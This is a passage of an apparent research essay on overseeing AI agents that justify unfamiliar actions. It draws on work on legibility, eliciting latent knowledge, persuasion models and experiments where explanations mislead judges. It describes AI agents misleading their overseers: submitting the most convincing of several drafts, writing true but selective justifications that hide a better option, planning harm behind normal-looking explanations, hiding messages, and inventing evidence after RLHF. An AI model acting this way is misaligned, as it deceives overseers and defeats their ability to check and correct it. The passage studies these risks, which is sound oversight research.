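People judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as training went on, although the small model, not people, had judged solutions during training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. But accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when training rewarded correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as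 60% for the method and 80% for rewarding correctness alone.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it, keeping the same answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained much as Kirchner and colleagues had done got 22.3%. Kim and Lee suggest that the single model may also have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. Their method avoided the loss of accuracy, but they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, so they did not establish how much legibility they gained.

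Both methods need an answer key during training, which exists for grade-school mathematics but usually not for the unfamiliar actions an overseer scores. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to the overseer's situation. They stopped each round when the share of correct solutions fell below 20%, and found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions.

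### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

An overseer may also be able to learn from an agent, so that actions that once looked strange become familiar. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without training on human games.

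The researchers looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero computes internally for each position. They represented a concept as a list of weights, $v$, and searched for weights that gave a higher total along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along a worse line it had considered:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

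Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the internal numbers after $t$ moves along the better and worse lines, and $T$ is the length of the line. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the total size of the weights, favours concepts that depend on only a few of these numbers.

The next test kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero didn't know but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than they fitted human games.

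Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts to them, and counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
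|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero's first move looks wasted until someone sees the continuation. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose.

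Performance improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept is one observation, the standard error calculated from their counts is at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the final puzzles may have been easier, or that the players may only have learned to look for stranger moves. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

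The study also measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable stand-in for good play because AlphaZero is so strong. But an overseer who learned to agree with an agent of unknown reliability would learn its mistakes too. Because the researchers selected concepts that another program could learn, the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

### Knowledge that no short argument conveys

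Some knowledge is difficult to put into a justification. Kirchner and colleagues mention recognising faces, which people do easily without being able to explain in words why a face belongs to a particular person. Christiano worried that an agent may similarly know an action is good from complicated regularities in its training data.

Suppose the shop's agent has learned from millions of server logs and proposes moving the database tonight because it predicts that a disk is about to fail. Its prediction combines hundreds of weak signals. If the agent lists only the three strongest, the engineer may reasonably dismiss each of them, and if it lists them all, there are too many for the engineer to weigh.

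Dai suggested letting the overseer look at the same data. He guessed that the overseer was at a disadvantage because the agent carries over what it learned from past examples, while the overseer starts afresh with each action. Christiano replied that an overseer with the data might still not be able to use it as well as the agent does. Training has repeatedly adjusted the agent to extract whatever helps it predict, and an engineer doesn't gain that ability by reading the logs. He thought access to the data gave some hope of solving the problem but didn't eliminate it.

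The engineer can still use the data to test the agent by giving it old logs it hasn't seen and counting how often its warnings preceded a real failure. If 90 of 100 did, the engineer would have a good reason to move the database, based on past cases that the engineer can check, even though nobody could say what the agent had noticed.

Christiano thought this kind of reasoning was too important to leave out, because an overseer who refused it would reject many good actions. But it brings back his worry about actions that only look good, and Dai gave an example of how this can mislead even a person working alone. Someone defending a network tries several changes, one of which happens to disable the attack detector. The records then show no attacks, so the defender makes the same change elsewhere. The engineer's test is fairly safe because a disk failure is hard to miss. But when an action is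 meant to prevent hidden harm, a clean record may only mean that nobody detected the harm.

It is unclear how much of what capable agents know is of this kind. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a neural network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Strong play may therefore depend on ideas that people have no words for yet. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves still seem to have learned some such ideas from examples alone, with each working through 36 to 48 difficult puzzles. An overseer could reasonably spend that effort on a type of action that an agent will propose many times, but probably not on a single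 decision an hour before a sale.

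## Why the reward can flow to false justifications

The engineer who read only the agent's text gave the false justification for switching off the cache the same score as the true one. One careless reading isn't much of an objection, because the engineer could have opened the test report. The more serious worry is that training will produce justifications like this regularly. It rests on four premises:

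1. The agent's reward depends on what the overseer believes after reading the justification, whether or not that belief is true.
2. Some bad actions have convincing justifications.
3. Training, or the agent's own search, will find them.
4. The overseer can't fully correct for this when scoring.

If all four hold, agents earn reward for false justifications and learn to write more of them. A justification is false here if it wrongly concludes that the action will have good results, even if every other statement in it is accurate.

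### Rewarding belief

Approval comes before the outcome, so a MONA agent gains by making an action look better than it is, as Farquhar and colleagues accept.

The best reply is that an overseer who checks claims will mostly believe true ones, and can also punish the false ones it catches. Suppose an accepted justification earns 1, saying nothing earns 0, and a justification that the overseer finds false costs the agent $c$. If the overseer catches a share $d$ of false justifications, writing one earns on average

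$$(1-d) - d\,c$$

This is negative whenever $c > (1-d)/d$. An overseer who catches half of false justifications needs a penalty above 1, and one who catches 5% needs a penalty above 19.

Large penalties also punish honest agents. If the overseer judges 5% of true justifications false, a penalty of 19 cancels the reward for writing them, and the agent does just as well by staying silent. Penalties can't deter falsehoods that the overseer never catches.

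In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes a way to deter forbidden actions that an overseer can't recognise from the action alone. The proposal assumes that designers can describe a set of advice that always includes at least one piece exposing what the agent conceals. It also requires estimating the chance of detection, which Saunders lists as an unsolved problem. An overseer of unfamiliar actions may have neither such a set of advice nor such an estimate.

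### How often bad actions convince

The damage from false justifications depends on how common they are. Suppose an unfamiliar action is good with probability 0.3, and that 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones come with a convincing justification. Out of 100 proposals, 30 are good and 70 are bad. The overseer finds 27 of the good ones and 14 of the bad ones convincing, so the chance that a convincing proposal is good is

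$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{27}{41} \approx 0.66$$

The justification has more than doubled the chance that the action is good. When a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good, it makes sense for the overseer to approve anything with at least an even chance of being good. Under that rule, it should approve this action.

Suppose 80% of bad actions come with a convincing justification. The overseer then finds 56 bad proposals convincing as well as the 27 good ones, so the chance that a convincing proposal is good falls to 27 in 83, or about 0.33, barely above the initial 0.3. The break-even point is 27 convincing proposals among the 70 bad ones, a rate of about 0.39.

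For formal proofs and claims that the overseer can test, the rate would stay well below that. The premise is much more plausible for arguments that the overseer can only follow and weigh. Experiments would be needed to find out how often people accept false arguments of that sort, but the agent can affect the rate.

### Submitting the best of several drafts

Suppose the agent writes three independent justifications for each action and submits the most convincing. If each draft for a bad action has a 0.2 probability of being convincing, the probability that at least one is convincing is $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 0.49. Good actions now get a convincing justification almost every time, but their rate was already high. The table shows the effect of adding more drafts.

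| Drafts | Good actions that convince | Bad actions that convince | Chance that a convincing action is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 0.47 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 67% | 0.39 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 89% | 0.32 |

With three drafts, the overseer should already refuse a proposal that it finds convincing. With enough drafts, the last column returns to 0.3, and reading the justification is a waste of time. This can happen just because the agent chooses which draft to submit, even if it doesn't write better or intend to deceive.

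Reinforcement learning selects in a similar way on a much larger scale, so a phrase that happens to hide a weak point from the overseer becomes more common even if the agent doesn't know why it works. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. This is a prediction from how training works, and the size of the effect will differ between tasks.

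There are two good replies. The first is that the drafts may not be independent. If one model writes all three, they may share the same flaw, and an overseer who would spot it in one draft would spot it in all of them. In the extreme case, the rate for bad actions stays at 20% however many drafts the agent writes. The second is that the agent has to know which draft the overseer will find most convincing. This reply weakens as training goes on, because the agent learns from every score what convinces this overseer.

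Dai made a broader objection in the exchange with Christiano, which was that an overseer could ask how much it would approve of an action if it had thought of it itself. The overseer would sometimes approve something with an unforeseen harm, but people make that mistake with their own plans too. Christiano replied that people normally understand why their own sophisticated plans work. The exceptions are plans they find by luck or through a very powerful search, and he considered such searches frightening for the same reason. People rarely search through thousands of plans for the one they will find most appealing.

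### Discounting for selection

An overseer that knows about the three drafts can do the same calculation, get 0.47 and refuse. It could also investigate a random sample of past approvals and become more sceptical if many had turned out badly. This is the most practical of the replies, and it may be good enough for harms that show up soon and clearly.

An estimate based on past proposals is less reliable when the agent is still learning, because the agent has changed since it made them. A sample of past approvals also misses any harm that nobody noticed.

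Scepticism that applies equally to every convincing justification also discourages the agent from proposing unfamiliar actions, but gives it no reason to prefer true justifications to false ones. If the engineer cuts the score for all of them from 0.8 to 0.5, the true and the false justification for switching off the cache both get 0.5. The agent will have a reason to prefer the true one only if the overseer can tell them apart.

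An overseer that discounts justifications with perfect accuracy can still gain nothing from them. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) derives the conditions under which one person gains by persuading another to change an action. Suppose, using the numbers above, that the justifications are convincing for all 30 good actions and for 30 of the 70 bad ones. An action with a convincing justification then has an even chance of being good, so the overseer is just willing to approve all 60. The 30 good approvals and the 30 bad ones cancel out, so the overseer does no better than if it had refused everything, while the agent goes from no approvals to 60.

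### An agent that searches for harmful plans

In the same online exchange, another participant described an agent that, unlike the one discussed so far, has a goal of its own. This agent searches all possible plans for one that scores highly on its harmful goal and also looks good to the overseer when accompanied by a normal explanation. It then outputs the plan and the explanation.

Penalizing confusing actions doesn't stop this agent, because it discards confusing plans during its search. Nor does asking for an explanation, because it only considers plans that come with one. The participant thought this was very unsafe if the agent is much more capable than the overseer, and was unsure what would happen if the overseer is more capable.

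Dai replied that training should get rid of such an agent. A similar agent that cares slightly more about looking good and slightly less about the harmful goal can propose plans that the overseer likes better, so training should move towards it. Enough training should produce an agent that doesn't pursue the harmful goal at all.

The participant agreed with this in theory but said that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee it in practice, because training doesn't always find the best possible agent. Suppose the most appealing harmless plan scores 0.82 and the most appealing harmful plan scores 0.80. Training favours the harmless plan by only 0.02, and an overseer's ordinary inconsistency could easily outweigh that difference. If both score 0.80, training doesn't favour either.

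Dai's argument leads to an agent that cares only about looking good. Such an agent no longer seeks out harm, but it has no reason to avoid harm that the overseer can't see. Dai also thought that optimising too hard for the overseer's good opinion would reliably trigger faults in how the overseer evaluates things, such as bugs in an automated overseer's code.

The participant also compared the searching agent to a lobbyist or a spy. Dai objected that a lobbyist knows more than the politician and has more time for the issue, whereas in the training scheme Christiano had in mind, the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. The participant conceded that the comparison was imperfect, and said the worry was mostly that nobody had a good account of why things would go well. The comparison fits the online shop much better, because the shop's agent has read more logs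 than the engineer ever will and the engineer has only an hour.

### Knowing what the agent knows

Christiano's name for what the overseer needs is informed oversight. An overseer has it if it can work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. The page on Arbital states the requirement more formally. Let $y$ be the agent's action, $U(y)$ its real value to the overseer, and $B(y)$ the reward that the overseer gives. The reward has to be an efficient estimate of the value from the agent's point of view, which means roughly that the agent can't predict how the two will differ:

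$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(y)] = \mathbb{E}_A[U(y)] \quad \text{for every action } y$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_A$ is an average according to the agent's own beliefs. If the equation holds, the action that the agent expects to earn the most reward is also the one it expects to be the most valuable. If it fails for even one action, the agent may be able to exploit the difference. For example, if an agent expects one action to be worth 0.7 and to earn 0.7, and another to be worth 0.4 but to earn 0.8 with the right justification, it expects to earn more by proposing the worse action.

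A more intelligent overseer may still not meet the requirement, because the agent may have had thoughts while choosing its action that the overseer didn't have. Arbital illustrates this with one-way functions, such as SHA-256, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. Suppose the overseer wants a string that is the output of such a function for some input beginning with 111. It can't recognise one by looking, however intelligent it is. But an agent that computed the string from a suitable input can reveal that input, and the overseer can run the function on it and check that the output matches.

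Now suppose the overseer wants a string that does not come from any short input beginning with 111. An agent that picks a string at random, as it is supposed to, has nothing comparable to reveal. It can only say that it picked at random, and an agent that secretly started from a forbidden input would say the same. In Arbital's more everyday version, the overseer wants pictures of cats without hidden messages. Since the overseer can't detect the messages, it has to give every cat picture the same score. In cases like these, someone who knows the secret can prove that the action is bad, but an agent that knows the secret earns more reward by not revealing it.

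Without informed oversight, the overseer must either trust arguments it can't assess or reject them and lose the good actions that some of them support. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano gives the example of an AI that defends its particle accelerator design with an incomprehensible physics argument.

### A reporter that repeats what people believe

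One way to find out what an AI knows is to train it to answer questions about its knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this training might produce an AI that says what people would believe anyway.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that protects a diamond by operating a high-security building's machinery. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the forecast footage, and the AI carries out a sequence whose footage looks good. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their footage looks perfect. The predictor's calculations must represent the tampering somewhere, since it correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show.

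The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will keep answering honestly in complicated ones.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage. They give identical answers in the simple situations. They differ only when the footage would fool a person, and the developers built the reporter for those cases.

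The human simulator may even score higher in training than the direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 situations and get 10 wrong. A perfect direct translator disagrees with the labels 10 times, while a perfect human simulator copies the mistakes and agrees every time.

Christiano and colleagues try several repairs and find a way for each to fail. In one, a trusted person tampers with the camera on purpose and then labels the footage truthfully. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the person exploits the ninth, someone watching may never think of that weakness, so a reporter that copies the watcher gives the wrong answer. A reporter that simulates a more thorough watcher, who checks all hundred, gives the right one. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

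Another repair is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator says "yes" both when the diamond is safe and when a fake has replaced it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that adds randomness to its answers.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in every case, so they rejected any method once they found a plausible way it could fail. They say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. Their argument shows that rewarding approved answers doesn't guarantee honest ones, but not how often it produces dishonest ones.

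The same problem arises for justifications, probably in a worse form. An agent that learns from the overseer's scores can do well by reporting its real grounds for an action or by writing whatever it predicts the overseer will accept. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside and worry that the two strategies would still score equally well. An overseer of unfamiliar actions can't set mistakes aside, because these are the actions it is most likely to misjudge, and each misjudgement rewards predicting the overseer over reporting honestly.

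### Checking one claim out of several

An overseer with little time can still choose its checks well. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) look for the best rule for a listener who can check only part of what a speaker says. The speaker knows all the facts and wants the listener to say yes regardless of them. The listener wants to say yes only when the facts justify it, and sets the rule in advance.

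One of their cases can be restated as a job application. An applicant has had three jobs, each equally likely to have gone well or badly, so there are eight possible histories. The employer wants to hire the applicant if at least two jobs went well, but has time to phone only one former employer.

| Employer's rule | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|
| Phone the most recent employer and ignore what the applicant says | 1/4 |
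| Let the applicant choose whom to phone, and hire if that job went well | 3/8 |
| Ask the applicant to name two jobs that went well, toss a coin to pick one, and hire if it did | 3/16 |

Under the coin-toss rule, every applicant with at least two successes is hired. An applicant with exactly one success has to falsely claim a second and is hired half the time. Three of the eight histories contain exactly one success, so the employer errs with probability $\tfrac{3}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{16}$. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule has a lower probability of error.

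Letting an applicant choose which reference is checked is worse than ignoring what the applicant says, because every applicant with a single success gets through. An engineer who opens only the file the agent points to follows much the same rule.

Imitation limits what any rule can achieve. Suppose the employer wants two successes out of two jobs. An applicant who succeeded only in the first job can say anything a fully qualified applicant can, and so can one who succeeded only in the second. One phone call can expose one of these impostors but not both. Glazer and Rubinstein show that, under any rule, the chances of a wrong decision about these three applicants add up to at least 1. With two facts and one check, the best rule errs at most a third of the time overall, and in some cases no rule can do better.

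The listener in their model can't punish a liar, but an overseer who trains an agent can. When a coin toss decides the check, a bluffer gets caught half the time, so by the earlier arithmetic a penalty larger than the reward would make bluffing unprofitable. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that a phone call always reveals the truth. *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification* (Silva, 2024) studies checks that give only an imperfect signal, and finds that whether the decision-maker benefits from listening to the agent depends on how that signal relates to what the agent knows.

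### Steering towards what looks good

An adviser can also distort a decision by choosing which option to put forward. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows that this happens even when the adviser and the decision-maker agree about which option is better.

In the example, an adviser knows the value of two projects and recommends one. The decision-maker can accept the recommendation or do neither project. Both people get the full value of whichever project goes ahead, but only the decision-maker gets anything if neither does. The risky project is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the steady project is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6.

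The steady project is worth 5 on average, and the risky one is worth 4. But an adviser who always recommends the better project will recommend the risky one only when it is worth 7, while the steady one is still worth 5 on average when recommended. If the fallback is worth 5.2, the decision-maker will accept the risky project and refuse the steady one.

That gives the adviser a reason to sometimes recommend the worse project. In the equilibrium that Che and colleagues derive, the decision-maker always accepts the risky project when it is recommended, but accepts the steady one only a quarter of the time. When the risky project is worth 1 and the steady one 4, the adviser recommends the risky one a third of the time, although both people would prefer the steady one. The adviser expects the same payoff from either recommendation, because a certain 1 equals a one-in-four chance of 4. Since the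 adviser sometimes doesn't recommend the steady project when it is worth only 4, its average value when recommended rises to 5.2, just enough for the decision-maker to consider it.

A better fallback makes the advice worse. As the fallback's value rises from 5 to 5.5, the adviser slants its advice more and the decision-maker gets less on average. Above 5.5, the decision-maker ignores the adviser. An overseer's fallback is usually a familiar action, so having good familiar actions may make an agent's advice about unfamiliar ones less reliable.

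A decision-maker does better by committing to the acceptance rates in advance. In this example, the adviser can then recommend the better project every time. Designers who fix a scoring rule before training are in a similar position. But in the general model, Che and colleagues find that even the best rule fixed in advance usually leaves some steering, though less than without the commitment.

Their adviser at least cares what the chosen project is worth, unlike an agent that earns reward only from approval. Suppose the shop's agent can propose either moving the database before a disk fails or tidying up old log files. Moving the database is worth 20 to the shop but is hard to explain, so the engineer approves it 20% of the time. Tidying the files is worth 2 and gets approved 90% of the time. An adviser with a stake in the shop compares $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ with $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ and proposes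 moving the database. If each approval earns the same reward, the agent compares only the approval rates, 0.2 and 0.9, and proposes tidying the files.

The agent can justify tidying the files using only true statements and never mention the disk. An engineer who checks every word of that justification will find no problem.

This also undermines the earlier arithmetic, which assumed that 30% of unfamiliar actions are good. That figure describes the actions the agent proposes, and training changes what it proposes. If the share of good ones falls to 15%, while justifications stay as convincing as before for both good and bad actions, the chance that a convincing proposal is good drops from 0.66 to 0.44, and the overseer should refuse it.

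## How judges respond to justifications in experiments

The earlier arithmetic used invented figures for how often a bad action comes with a convincing justification. Researchers can measure something close to this by showing a judge the same answer with and without a justification. Any systematic change in the verdict then comes from the justification.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI models that can read images as judges. Each judge saw an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer. Without an answer key, the judge chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main set had 180 questions, 96 with a wrong proposed answer and 84 with a right one.

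The researchers kept the answers fixed and tested three kinds of explanation. The first was a plain justification of 80 to 100 words. For the answer "Ethiopia" to a question about national incomes, for example, it described where the lines on a chart ended on the right, with Pakistan's lowest and Ethiopia's just above. The second was the chain of thought that the answering model wrote along with its answer. For the third, a model rewrote the reasoning to persuade, using one of 41 techniques such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts.

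| What the judge read with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Deliberate persuasion led judges to accept no more wrong answers than an ordinary explanation did. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of rhetoric was unrelated to how many wrong answers judges accepted. Forbidding flattery and threats would therefore give an overseer little protection.

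Explanations also overturned verdicts that judges had seemed sure of. Judges that called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation accepted it 36% to 39% of the time when they saw one. Some of these reversals are ordinary inconsistency, because judges also reversed 10% of these verdicts when they read empty boilerplate about "carefully examining the image".

The text has this effect only if it supports the particular answer. Boilerplate made judges slightly less willing to accept answers overall, and an explanation taken from another question made them reject far more answers, both right and wrong.

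### Willingness to accept and ability to tell right from wrong

After reading an explanation, the judges rejected fewer answers, both wrong and right. They may have become less able to tell wrong answers from right ones, or more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, distinguishes between these possibilities.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the judge accepts every answer above some bar. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. Let $R_w$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and $R_r$ the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

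$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. The first measure, $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make on the judge, and it is 0 if the judge can't tell them apart. The second, $c$, is the judge's threshold for accepting an answer, so a lower value means the judge accepts more readily.

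With no explanation, the average rates in the table give $z(0.424) = -0.19$ and $z(0.233) = -0.73$, so $d' = 0.54$ and $c = -0.46$. With a plain justification, $d'$ is 0.61 and $c$ is $-0.84$. Judges who see a justification therefore set a much lower bar but are barely better at telling right from wrong.

Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and then averaged them. The bar fell for 12 of the 14 judges, and the average drop was 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation. The average change in $d'$ was between +0.04 and +0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. For plain justifications, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to +0.26. Since $d'$ started at about 0.5, that interval is wide enough to include both a useful improvement and a real loss.

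On the average rates here, the ratio $t/f$ of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones fell slightly when judges saw a justification. Without an explanation, judges accepted 76.7% of right answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.33. With a plain justification, they accepted 87.4% and 70.3%, a ratio of 1.24. But rejections became more informative, because wrong answers went from being 1.8 times as likely as right ones to be rejected to 2.4 times as likely.

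Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because the judges' gains on right answers nearly offset their losses on wrong ones. If the same changes held elsewhere, plain justifications would raise accuracy when fewer than about 46% of answers are wrong and lower it otherwise. With nine wrong answers in ten, accuracy would fall by about ten points. Becoming more willing to approve is therefore much riskier for an overseer who sees mostly bad proposals.

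### Two judges that held out, and attempts to fix the rest

Two judges rejected more wrong answers after reading explanations. The share they rejected rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

The content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its threshold for accepting an answer rose by about the same small amount for all three types of explanation and for empty boilerplate. With explanations, GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with $d'$ rising by between 0.22 and 0.50, but boilerplate alone raised it by 0.29. On a second set of questions, about objects in photographs, explanations did make Luna accept more wrong answers.

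Cai and colleagues ran every judge at the lowest reasoning setting its developer offered, so stronger judges that reason more might resist the effect better. In a separate test, however, asking judges to reason before giving a verdict didn't remove it.

The researchers also tried adding one sentence to the instructions for ten of the judges. Telling judges to be conservative about accepting answers worked best against persuasive explanations, increasing their rejection of wrong answers by 25%. Telling them to work out their own answer first increased it by 13%, and warning them that the explanation might be biased or persuasive helped less. Results varied widely between judges. The conservative instruction raised one model's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points and lowered another's by one point.

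Telling judges to be conservative raises their threshold for approval again, which is sensible if lowering that threshold is all the justifications did. The instruction can't by itself make judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Working out the answer independently might, but a judge that knows the answer can still accept a wrong one. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly themselves, but they rejected only 84% of deliberately wrong answers presented without an explanation and 77% of those presented with a persuasive one.

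Pointing at evidence can mislead a judge too. On the questions about photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers shown alone and 57.5% of those with a plain justification. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object the answer named, the figure dropped to 50.3%. The box correctly showed where the object was, but this had no bearing on whether the object was the right answer. An overseer who finds a cited file where the agent said it would be could make the same mistake.

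### People reading arguments for and against

Human judges also change their minds when they read an explanation. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) selected the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a short argument for each answer and another against it. For a question about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, GPT-4o argued for "bedroom" because it is quiet and private, and against it because many people share a bedroom.

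People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers collected 3,000 ratings, five for each answer in each condition, and compared them with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no argument. The table shows the averages for questions about social situations and about general knowledge.

| Argument shown | Social, right answer | Social, wrong answer | General, right answer | General, wrong answer |
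|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Reading a supporting argument led people to rate wrong answers as more plausible and right answers as less plausible. The gap between right and wrong answers narrowed from 1.77 points to 1.03 for the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 for the general ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious. The models they tested as raters instead rated right answers higher after reading an argument for them.

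This is a hard test of justifications, because people already know where they can listen to the radio and can learn little from an argument about it. The overall shift in ratings for the social questions with a supporting argument could also be due to chance ($p = 0.069$). Still, the arguments changed people's judgement on questions where people are the experts, even though they contained no new evidence about the situation.

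### People advised by one model

Open consultancy, in which a model picks an answer and argues for it, is closer to an agent justifying an unfamiliar action. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied it in *Confirmation bias* (2025), using two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Most people can't answer these questions unaided.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to an OpenAI model, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference overall, although they did better than the others on questions the model got wrong.

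The second study gave people much more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 hired freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The arguments contained claims that a reader could look up, such as which of two Lojban words means "cry".

With both the argument and their own research, these participants got 74% of the questions right, no better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting GPT-4's answer every time. Ten people who did the research without any AI advice averaged 73%. Half of the participants also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, and they scored 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

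People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. This happened even among participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. People may have become more confident in the answer whenever they found that any claim supporting it was true.

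The same risk applies to the engineer at the online shop, who confirmed the agent's three claims before approving the cache change. Each true claim makes the engineer more confident, whether or not it bears on the weakest point in the agent's justification. It would help the engineer to decide, before checking the claims, which finding would be a reason to reject the proposal.

### Training a model to win approval

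The models in these experiments had not been trained on the judges' verdicts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested what happens after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method usually trains a model to score well with a second model that imitates human ratings.

In one task, a small language model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it in two ways, using a reward based on either people's judgements of such arguments or general chatbot ratings. People who could see the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

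| Reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements in error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| General chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |

The model's accuracy barely changed, but with the first reward, the people judging it did worse than chance. Besides lowering their bar, as in the study by Cai and colleagues, they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to the evaluators' feedback, the trained model selectively cited or invented supporting evidence and hid subtle causal errors in its arguments.

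The same happened when students judged computer programs, with ten minutes for each one and the option to run their own tests. After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, although the programs were hardly more often correct, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In training, programs earned reward by passing the two simplest available tests, which resembled the tests the students tended to write, rather than through human ratings.

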